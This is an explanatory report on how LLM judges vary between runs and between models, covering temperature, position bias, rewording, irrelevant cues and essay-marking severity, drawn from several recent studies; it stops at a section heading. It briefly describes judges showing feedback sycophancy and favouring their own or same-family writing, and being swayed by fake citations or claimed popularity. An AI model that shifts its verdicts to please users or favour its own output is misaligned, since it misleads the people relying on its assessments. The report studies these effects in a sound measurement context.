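# Run-to-run variation and model-specific bias when language models judge texts and opinions

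## What is an LLM judge, and what can differ between two of its verdicts?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, that a person or program asks to score, compare or criticise a text. It may return a verdict (a score, a choice between texts, or a yes or no) or a critique, which is an assessment in prose, with or without a verdict. A run is one call to a judge that returns one verdict or critique. Two runs on the same text can return different verdicts by chance, because language models usually generate text by random draws. Verdicts can also differ because some models mark more strictly than others, or because something the user has said about the text pushes the score up or down. Repeating a run reveals chance variation, but it does not correct a model that marks every essay two points too low.

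Developers of AI systems use judges to rank chatbots on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), because many of the questions have no single right answer and paying people to read thousands of replies is slow and costly. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists a use in training, called learning from AI feedback, where a model's preferences between answers replace human ones. Models now grade essays too, and Sunkavalli (2026) observes in *LLM Judges as Raters* that they often replace purpose-built scoring software based on agreement statistics alone. Scientists ask models to review manuscripts, and writers paste drafts into a chat window and ask what is wrong with them. Despite this range of uses, much of the evidence about judges comes from ranking chatbot answers, where researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with public collections of human votes.

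Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and studied it systematically for the first time in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, though they and others had already tried it. Their strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

In pairwise judging, the model receives two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores one text alone. Either form can include a reference answer for comparison, and some pipelines use listwise judging, which covers many texts at once. A judge can also write free-text criticism, which *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists with scoring and ranking as a common form of LLM judgment.

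Pairwise judging scales badly, since ten texts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. It is also prone to position bias, where the judge favours an answer because it comes first or last. Pointwise scoring avoids both problems, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that it is important for rubric-based grading and educational feedback, where a score has to be meaningful without comparison to other texts. But Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scores to miss small differences between texts, and to shift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes.

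The two forms can also give different results on the same material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times in each form on 29 questions, each with a pair of good answers. On a ten-point scale, the average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners in the pairwise runs. A pairwise verdict alone does not show how large the difference is.

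### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a number $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model can often set. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and high temperatures spread it more evenly.

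In a hypothetical example, a judge is about to write its score, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 20% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 30% for an 8. Half of all runs will return something other than 7. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a 7 rises to about 66%. At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely token, so the score is 7 every time.

So one verdict is a draw from a distribution, and *TrustJudge* (2025) formally models it as a random variable with a probability for each possible score. Reducing the distribution to its most likely value loses information. A second essay with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% would also get a 7 at temperature 0, although its mean is 6.9 and the first essay's is 7.1. Yes/no verdicts lose even more. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes such a verdict as a one-bit degradation of the underlying probability, because a "yes" at 51% and a "yes" at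 97% look the same. If the provider exposes token probabilities, a user can use them to compute the mean score instead. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two approaches on benchmarks with known human preferences, and the mean did better than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that setting the temperature to 0 hides the spread in a model's replies without changing the model's uncertainty. Replies can still differ at this setting, and Yagubyan suggests technical causes such as the batching of requests and floating-point rounding.

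Many judges write out some reasoning before the score, and much of the chance variation then enters during the reasoning. Each sentence becomes input for the next, and by the end the text already written has largely determined the score. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o scored single answers on one benchmark, the standard deviation of its score distribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. But the narrower distribution applies only to one particular chain of reasoning, and another run may produce different reasoning and a different score.

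Earlier conversation can also change a verdict. A language model keeps no record of previous calls, so chat software sends the earlier messages along with each new one, and some applications add stored notes about the user. A fresh session is a run with neither earlier messages nor stored notes. It removes the influence of an earlier argument about the text or of the user's remembered profession. The verdict can still be affected by the system prompt (standing instructions that an application's operator puts before every conversation), by anything the new request says about the text, and by the model's own leanings, which come from training. Opening a new chat window does not always produce a fresh session, because stored notes may carry over.

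### Five parts of a score

Researchers in educational measurement met the same tangle with human examiners, and they dealt with it by writing a score as a sum. A version that fits LLM judges has five parts:

**score = text quality + judge severity + the judge's taste for this text + framing effect + run-to-run noise**

"Judge" here means a model together with fixed scoring instructions and settings. Severity is a judge's general tendency to score lower or higher than other judges, and a strict judge has a negative severity in this sum. Taste is the amount a judge repeatedly adds to or subtracts from a particular text's score, beyond its severity. Taste includes self-preference, which is a judge's favour for its own writing beyond what the quality warrants, and family preference, which is the same favour for writing by models from the same developer.

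A framing effect is the change in a judge's average verdict when the text stays the same but the request describes it or its author differently. A shift in the direction the user appears to want is called feedback sycophancy. Some framing effects are reasonable. A model's score may change when the request says the writer is nine years old, just as a teacher may apply a different standard to a child's work. Run-to-run noise is the variation in one judge's verdicts across runs on identical input. Repeating the run, called resampling, shows how large that variation is.

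Systematic bias is an error in a consistent direction that remains after averaging many runs, whereas noise averages out. Severity, taste and framing can all produce systematic bias.

Sunkavalli estimated four of the five parts, all but framing, by having 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. Replication was the smallest of the four, at 7.8% of the total variance. Each part needs its own comparison:

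| Part | What to vary | What to hold fixed | What to read off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | Only the run | Text, judge, framing | Spread of the verdicts |
| Framing effect | The description of the text or author | Text, judge | Difference between the average verdicts |
| Severity | The judge | A large set of texts, neutral framing | Difference between the judges' averages over the whole set |
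| Taste for this text | The judge and the text | Neutral framing | The gap on this text, less the general severity gap |
| Text quality | The source of the score | Text | Comparison with an outside standard, such as human scores |

Several of these comparisons fail if each judge runs only once per text, because the judge's taste can't then be separated from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". Text quality is harder to isolate, because comparing model verdicts with one another can't establish what score a text should get. Sunkavalli used the human scores on the essays as the zero point. Human-anchored calibration corrects a judge's scores using a small set of texts that people have also scored.

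In an invented example, models X and Y each score the same essay on a ten-point scale, three times after a neutral request and three times after the user adds "I wrote this".

| | Neutral request | After "I wrote this" | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 7, 7, 8 (mean 7.33) | 8, 9, 8 (mean 8.33) | 1.0 |
| Model Y | 5, 6, 5 (mean 5.33) | 5, 6, 6 (mean 5.67) | 0.33 |

In the neutral runs, the two models' mean scores differ by 2.0 points. Each set of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the difference between any two means has a standard error of about 0.47. The gap between the models is more than four times that and hard to attribute to chance. X's framing effect is about twice the standard error, which is suggestive but not secure with three runs per set. Y's framing effect comes from a single run that returned a 6 where a 5 would have matched the neutral set, and that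 is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

With only one essay, we can't tell how much of the 2.0-point gap comes from severity and how much from taste. Suppose X and Y also scored fifty other essays neutrally, and X's scores averaged 1.5 points higher. Then about 1.5 points of the gap would come from a difference in severity, and the remaining 0.5 would be specific to this essay. We still wouldn't know whether the essay deserves a 7 or a 5.

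The sum is a simplification because scores have a ceiling. A framing that adds a point to a middling essay cannot add one to an essay that already has a 10. Rasch models, a standard tool for studying examiners, handle this by working with odds. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the log-odds of a text getting one score rather than the score just below it equal the text's quality minus the rater's severity, the difficulty of the criterion, and the difficulty of that step on the scale.

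The wording of the scoring instructions can also affect a verdict, and Messing gives it a separate term. Resampling under one fixed wording never reveals this variation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated a judge that always returned the same score under a given wording. Its dependability across different wordings averaged only 0.865, where 1 is perfect.

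### Repeatability and agreement

A judge is reliable if its verdicts repeat, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. A judge that scored essays only by length would be perfectly reliable but a poor guide to writing quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found in *Reliability without Validity* that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 despite substantial position bias in their pairwise verdicts. When Qwen judged each pair in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time, 19 percentage points above an even split.

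Two figures measure a judge's consistency on a single item. The minority share is the share of runs that do not return the most common verdict. If 86 of 100 runs choose essay A and 14 choose essay B, the minority share is 14%. The pair disagreement rate is the chance that two runs return different verdicts. In the same example, two runs can disagree by returning A then B or B then A, so the rate is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. For any number of possible verdicts, the rate is one minus the sum of the verdicts' squared shares.

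People easily confuse the minority share with the chance that a re-run changes the verdict. Yagubyan calls the minority share a "flip rate" and reads an average of about 14% as meaning that one evaluation in seven would change on a re-run. For an item with an 86/14 split, the chance of a change is nearly one in four.

Comparing a judge with a person, or with another judge, raises a further problem, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the case of two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. Chance alone would make them agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than nothing. Chance-corrected statistics subtract the luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two fixed raters and categorical labels:

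$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the raters in the example, it is −0.05. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews a medical study in which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59.

A large drop from raw agreement to kappa may not come from correcting for chance alone. Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to explain that drop by itself, which is implausible for labels they describe as balanced. The 85% figure excludes items that people called ties, which may explain part of the gap.

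Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. If two judges each fail 5 texts out of 100 and agree on 94, kappa is only 0.37. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures, which is sensible when one label is much more common than the others.

Krippendorff's alpha generalises the idea to any number of raters and to data with missing scores. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when the score decides whether a system is deployed. These thresholds are conventions, and a judge that meets them may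 still be measuring the wrong thing.

The usual measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between texts. If the essays' average scores have a variance of 3 and the runs scatter around those averages with a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Caban recommends the version that requires the scores themselves to match. An ordinary correlation does not require this, so a judge that gives every essay two points less than a human marker still correlates perfectly with that marker. When the intraclass correlation comes from one judge's repeated runs, as in Yagubyan, a high value does not prove that the judge has picked out the better texts, because its preferences for particular texts repeat from run to run just as the texts' quality does.

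## How often does a judge change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed?

When researchers give a judge identical input twice, the verdict almost never changes in some experiments and changes more than a third of the time in others. The rate depends on the model, its temperature, how close the texts are, how the judge has to express its verdict, and what the researcher counts as a change.

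### Fifty runs on close pairs

Yagubyan used 29 questions in ten categories, including writing, coding, reasoning and ethics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, deliberately close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The mean minority share was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall.

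Few questions were close to that average. The median minority share was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on roughly a third of the questions. But on 8 of the 29 questions (28%), each judge had a minority share above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's minority share reached 56%. It could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie, and the most common of the three verdicts came up in only 44% of the runs.

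The stable questions mostly asked for knowledge, roleplay or information extraction, and the unstable ones involved coding, writing and reasoning. With two to four questions per category, these differences were not statistically significant. The two judges also differed in which kinds of questions produced unstable verdicts. On the ethics questions, the minority share was 0% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for GPT-4.1-mini.

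The study used close pairs, which Yagubyan describes as a stress test, and randomised the order of the two answers between runs. Both choices push the 13.6% up. A judge that always picked the first answer would have no run-to-run noise, but under random ordering it would favour each answer about half the time and have a minority share near 50%. The 13.6% therefore mixes noise with position bias, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

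Yagubyan also reports position bias, citing answer A's majority on 21 of 29 questions (72%) when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. But answer A was always GPT-4o-mini's own answer, and shuffling the order should largely cancel the effect of position on a majority. The 72% may therefore reflect a preference for the answer rather than its position, and the paper lists self-preference as a possible confound.

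Taking the most common verdict from several runs reduces the noise. Yagubyan tested how many runs this takes by drawing random subsets of the 50 runs and checking how often a subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough to reach an average of 90%, and 11 were enough to reach 95%. On the 15 questions where at least 10% of runs gave the minority verdict, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

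Simple probability explains why the improvement slows down. If a judge prefers essay A in 86% of runs, a majority of three runs will pick A about 95% of the time. If it prefers A in only 60% of runs, a majority of three will pick A 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 will pick A 75% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 runs. Most of the extra runs therefore go to near-ties, where reporting the 60/40 split is more informative than reporting only the winner.

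Scores for single answers also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale across runs on the same question. A single score therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the paired answers. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging confidently picks winners where there is little evidence of a difference in quality.

The scale may also have hidden a real difference between the answers. They averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. A judge that names the same winner in all 50 runs has a repeatable preference, even if its scores are nearly equal. This experiment can't show whether pairwise judging exaggerates trivial differences or a crowded scale hides real ones.

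### Re-runs at temperature 0

The usual way to make a judge repeatable is to fix the model version and set the temperature to 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested how well this works with four judges on Google's cloud platform: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judge evaluated the same stored answers from ten models in ten runs. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10. The answers always appeared in the same order, so position bias could not change a verdict between runs.

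Ayyagari and Yagubyan use "flip" differently. Ayyagari measures the pair disagreement rate, which is the share of the 45 possible pairs of ten runs in which the verdicts differ, including a change from a win to a tie. Yagubyan measures the minority share, which averages 13.6%. If ties are rare, that average corresponds to a pair disagreement rate between 14% and 24%, depending on how the minority verdicts are spread over the questions.

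| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

On the two pairwise benchmarks, the rates range from 0.13% to 9.7%. The MT-Bench column instead measures how often two runs differ on which of two models scored higher on a question.

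Most comparisons never wavered. Gemini gave more than one verdict on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and within that group about 40% of run pairs disagreed. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate of 4.9%. The 40% looks alarming, but it was similar for all four judges (34% to 40%), and Ayyagari shows why it reveals little about any of them. If $a$ of ten runs return one verdict and the rest return another, the share of disagreeing pairs is

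$$\frac{a(10-a)}{45}$$

If one run in ten differs from the rest, 20% of the pairs of runs disagree, and an even split gives 56%. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%. So a figure near 40% only means that the items with inconsistent verdicts include many kinds of split. The judges differ in how many items they judge inconsistently.

These changes mostly cancel out when a ranking combines hundreds of verdicts. Gemini ranked the same model first and kept the same models in its top three and top five in all ten runs, and no model's overall win or loss against the GPT-4 baseline reversed. The noisier judges produced less stable rankings. On Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in more than half of the run pairs, although its first place never did. Claude Haiku's top five changed in more than a third of run pairs despite its very low flip rate,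 because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

Even if a judge always repeated its verdicts, much of such a ranking would remain uncertain. Ayyagari resampled the benchmark questions many times, drawing one run per question, and checked whether neighbouring models kept their order. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs could not be ordered with 95% confidence. The count was still six after removing the run-to-run variation, because 500 questions are too few to distinguish models with such close scores.

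Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, based on developers' product tiers, model generations, public leaderboards and two personal guesses. Twelve held in all ten Gemini runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them. Of the seven that failed, three did so because the judges picked different winners and two because a judge's verdict changed between runs. In the other two, every judge consistently ranked the models in the opposite order.

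That test is strict, since a single contrary run fails an ordering. If each judge's majority verdict counts instead, ten of the 15 orderings hold. The orderings are a small, hand-picked set, so eight out of 15 does not estimate how many published comparisons would hold. About 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off by a length limit, and judges may have differed in how they penalised this.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee repetition

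Even at temperature 0, the output can vary between calls because the numbers $z_k$ used to compute the token probabilities can differ slightly.

One reason is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model's $z_k$ values depend on an enormous number of such sums.

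A graphics processor splits each long sum into pieces and adds up the partial results. How it splits the sum can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. That number depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can't control.

Many large models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If each expert can handle only so many tokens per batch, other users' requests in the batch can affect where a token is sent, so the same token may go to a different expert on another occasion. Providers may also spread requests over several generations of hardware.

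A tiny difference in $z_k$ usually has no effect, because one token scores well above the rest. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, the same difference can change which one the software picks, and a single changed word early in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict. If a judge writes a long explanation before its verdict, there are hundreds of points where this can happen.

Ayyagari treats batching, expert routing and hardware differences as hypotheses about what causes the variation. The cloud service returned only the judges' outputs, so the experiment could measure the variation but not trace its source. Earlier work by Atil and colleagues (2024), which Ayyagari cites, could not trace the source either. It found that accuracy varied by up to 15% when five models repeated the same tasks at supposedly deterministic settings.

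Position bias may be a simpler explanation for some of the variation at temperature 0. When Yagubyan repeated the pairwise test at that setting, with ten runs per question, the mean minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests technical causes for the remaining variation. But if the order of the answers still varied between runs, as it did in the main experiment, position bias would also produce this variation. GPT-4.1-mini's minority share reached 50% on one question, which is what a judge that always prefers the same position would produce.

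### Swapping the answers

Norman and colleagues measured the effects of repetition and answer order separately. In this part of their study, 17 judges evaluated each pair of answers three to five times in each order, at temperature 0 and with response caching off so that every reply was new. The table shows seven of the judges. Repeat reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across runs, and the swap columns give the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answer order was reversed. JudgeBench is a set of 350 comparisons, including mathematics and coding problems, in which one answer is objectively correct.

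| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Changed by swap, MT-Bench | Changed by swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

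Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, but it also changed its verdict most often when the order of the answers was swapped. The average share of changed verdicts across all judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench, and they were also the two judges that agreed best with its correct answers. A plausible explanation is that a judge falls back on position when it can't tell which answer is right. For example, two answers to a hard mathematics problem are easier to tell apart for a judge that can solve the problem than for a weaker one.

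Swapping the answers requires a second run, so these percentages also include ordinary run-to-run noise. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs, but it favoured one position by only 2 percentage points over the whole benchmark and had the lowest repeat reliability of the group. Much of its switching was probably either noise or a preference for the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, which cancelled out overall.

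Qwen's figures are harder to reconcile. When a verdict reverses after the order is swapped, the same position wins both times; otherwise each position wins once. So if 18.9% of verdicts reverse and ties are few, the favoured position can win at most about 59% of the time. Norman and colleagues report about 69%. The two figures come from separate sets of runs, and ties may be counted differently in each. Both indicate a strong position bias, but its size is uncertain.

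### Rewording the instructions

The wording of a request can change a verdict even when its meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the judging instructions and tested both versions on ten questions, running each judge 20 times per question with each version. The majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases. However, the second version also added step-by-step instructions, so it did more than rephrase the first. The majority can also change by chance on near-tied questions, even with 20 runs.

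Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, accounted for chance by comparing the effect of rewording a judge's instructions with the effect of repeating them unchanged. They took 880 items with human labels and wrote five versions of the instructions for each of four tasks. For factuality, for example, one version uses the phrase "factually correct" and another uses "accurate". Each of 25 judges received an item under two of the five versions, twice per version. All the judges ran at temperature 0 except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept a temperature setting.

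The effect of rewording is the agreement between the two wordings minus the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording. Suppose a judge returns verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ under the second. Two runs under the first wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, two under the second with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, and one run under each with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. The expected difference is

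$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

This is never positive, and it is zero only if the wording does not change the probabilities. The wording therefore almost certainly has some effect, so it is more useful to ask how large the effect is.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
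| Say whether a statement is correct | yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 2 percentage points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice, although they did so after seeing the first judge's results. Models from the same developer tend to behave alike, so the 25 judges are weaker evidence than 25 unrelated ones would be. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the effects on coherence and factuality were clearly larger than 2 points, but the evidence was not strong enough to show the same for the two tasks where the judge chooses between A and B.

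The rating scale accounts for much of the result on coherence, because a judge with five possible scores has more ways to disagree with itself than a judge with two. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and scores of 1 to 3 into "low", the average effect shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4, though splitting the scale elsewhere would have changed the size of the reduction. Most disagreements on the five-point scale were between adjacent scores. If a summary's score drops from 4 to 3 after a change of wording, the judge's assessment probably hasn't changed much.

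A judge can appear insensitive to rewording because its scores already change often when the wording stays the same. On coherence, one of the DeepSeek V4 Flash entries matched its own earlier score in 63.0% of repeats and in 62.8% of cases when the wording changed, a difference of 0.2 points. Llama 3 8B matched itself in 100% of repeats and in 66.8% of cases across wordings, a difference of 33.2 points. Yet a user who rewords the instructions would see the score change about equally often with either model.

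The formula also shows that the drop in agreement understates the effect of rewording when a judge is noisy. If rewording moves a consistent judge from always choosing A to always choosing B, agreement falls by 100 percentage points. If it moves a noisy judge from choosing A 70% of the time to choosing it 30% of the time, the preferred answer also reverses, but agreement falls by only 16 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages every case in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

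The researchers' main assumption is that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, but no independent person or model checked this. If one wording of the coherence task suggests a stricter standard, a lower score would be reasonable. The researchers also had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark in which the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose A appeared both accurate and perfectly stable.

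### Adding irrelevant cues

The most recent comparison, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), tested eight typed decision models against seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. A typed decision model is a new kind of judge that takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. Most are language models that a developer has retrained for the purpose.

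The study started with 972 prompts, each with a question and two answers, one known to be better, and made over 13,000 altered versions. Some swapped the answers or padded one with extra words. Others added a fake citation, a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, or a note that one assistant loves eating pasta. In one test, the alteration broke the reasoning in the better answer, so a good judge should have changed its verdict.

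The researchers sent each original prompt twice to measure ordinary variation. If a judge repeats 98% of its verdicts when the prompt is identical but only 90% when a fake citation is added, the citation accounts for the additional 8 percentage points of changed verdicts. They called a judge biased on a test only if this excess was above 5 points with some statistical confidence.

By that standard, each typed decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. All eight models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, which the 2026 LLM judges hardly did. Several also sided with the answer that most people supposedly preferred or that a famous model had supposedly written. Yet the typed decision models repeated their verdicts more consistently than the 2026 LLM judges. Like Qwen 3 8B, they were highly repeatable but biased. Judging by their probabilities, most cues mainly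 changed verdicts the models had been unsure of.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer with a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. It is debatable, though, whether tone is irrelevant. Both original answers in this test reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. The instructions told the judges to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, but the researchers do not list tone among the things to ignore. A judge that marks down an angry explanation of a mathematics problem may be applying a standard that many teachers share. A fake citation or a remark about pasta is a better test because it is more clearly irrelevant.

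### Why some judges look almost perfectly stable

Several of these results show very little variation. In *JudgeSense*, a third of the judge-task combinations had repeat agreement of 99% or more. Norman and colleagues found an average repeat reliability of 0.944 on MT-Bench, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts. These results are compatible with Yagubyan's 13.6% because the experiments differ in ways that affect stability.

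The most obvious difference between these studies is temperature. Yagubyan's main experiment used temperature 1, while the studies that found high stability mostly used 0. Norman and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, one by Haldar and Hockenmaier, judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

How close the two texts are also matters. In a pilot study, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare answers from two related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. The judge's pair disagreement rate was 2.9%, about twenty times the rate in the main experiment, where one of the two answers always came from an early version of GPT-4. The pilot also let the judge state its verdict in free text, whereas the main experiment required a fixed format, so closeness may not explain the whole difference. But an effect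 of closeness fits Yagubyan's data, in which changes in verdict were concentrated on about half of the questions.

A judge's scores can also vary more when it lacks information. MT-Bench questions come in two turns, and the second may ask the model to revise its previous answer. Ayyagari showed the judges each turn without the other, and Gemini's scores for second-turn answers varied about twice as much between runs as its scores for first-turn answers.

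How often a judge repeats its verdict depends heavily on the verdict's form, even with the same model and setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 96.2% of its choices between two passages in *JudgeSense* but only 67.0% of its five-point coherence scores. When a judge replies in free text, a program also has to find the verdict, which can fail. In Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of Gemini's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the model had repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed format almost eliminated these failures. Claude Sonnet repeated only 78.9% of its passage choices in *JudgeSense*, but nearly half of its replies on that task were refusals or unreadable, so missing answers may have lowered the figure more than changed choices did.

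Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in three of the studies, and its stability depends heavily on the set-up. Its repetition was near-perfect in Ayyagari's study, but some of that could come from caching, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored replies. Norman and colleagues switched caching off and measured a repeat reliability of 0.935 for Haiku on MT-Bench, below ten of the other 16 judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Haiku repeated 99.8% of its coherence scores when they called it directly, but only 68.4% when they ran the same items through an agent harness, software that wraps a model in its own instructions and tools. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and offered no control over temperature. On yes/no questions about facts, the drop was much smaller, from 100% to 91.0%.

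Pasting a draft into a chat application is more like using the harness than calling the model directly. The application adds its own instructions and usually does not let the user set the temperature, and asking for a mark out of ten lets the model choose among many neighbouring scores. The near-perfect repeat rates from controlled experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much the mark would change if the writer asked again.

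## How differently do different models score the same text?

Switching to a different judge model usually changes a score more than rerunning the same one. The most detailed evidence is Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, which used a 1,000-point scale. When a typical judge scored the same essay repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points.

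### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The study used two public collections of student writing. One has 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other has 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 automated-scoring competition. Two trained people had independently marked each of these English essays.

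The panel had six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3 32B. Each judge scored every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7, returning only numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, so only 11 of the 12 judges scored the English essays. Because all the judges scored the same essays, a difference between their averages can't come from one judge getting weaker essays.

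Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the scores, although no independent party confirmed the timing. The study is a single-author preprint. All the models ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, and none came from OpenAI or Google.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays are of uncertain quality because they come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. If those markers were generous, every judge will look stricter than it is by the same amount. This doesn't affect the gap between two judges, because subtracting one judge's average from the other's cancels out the human score.

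### Equal correlation, different severity

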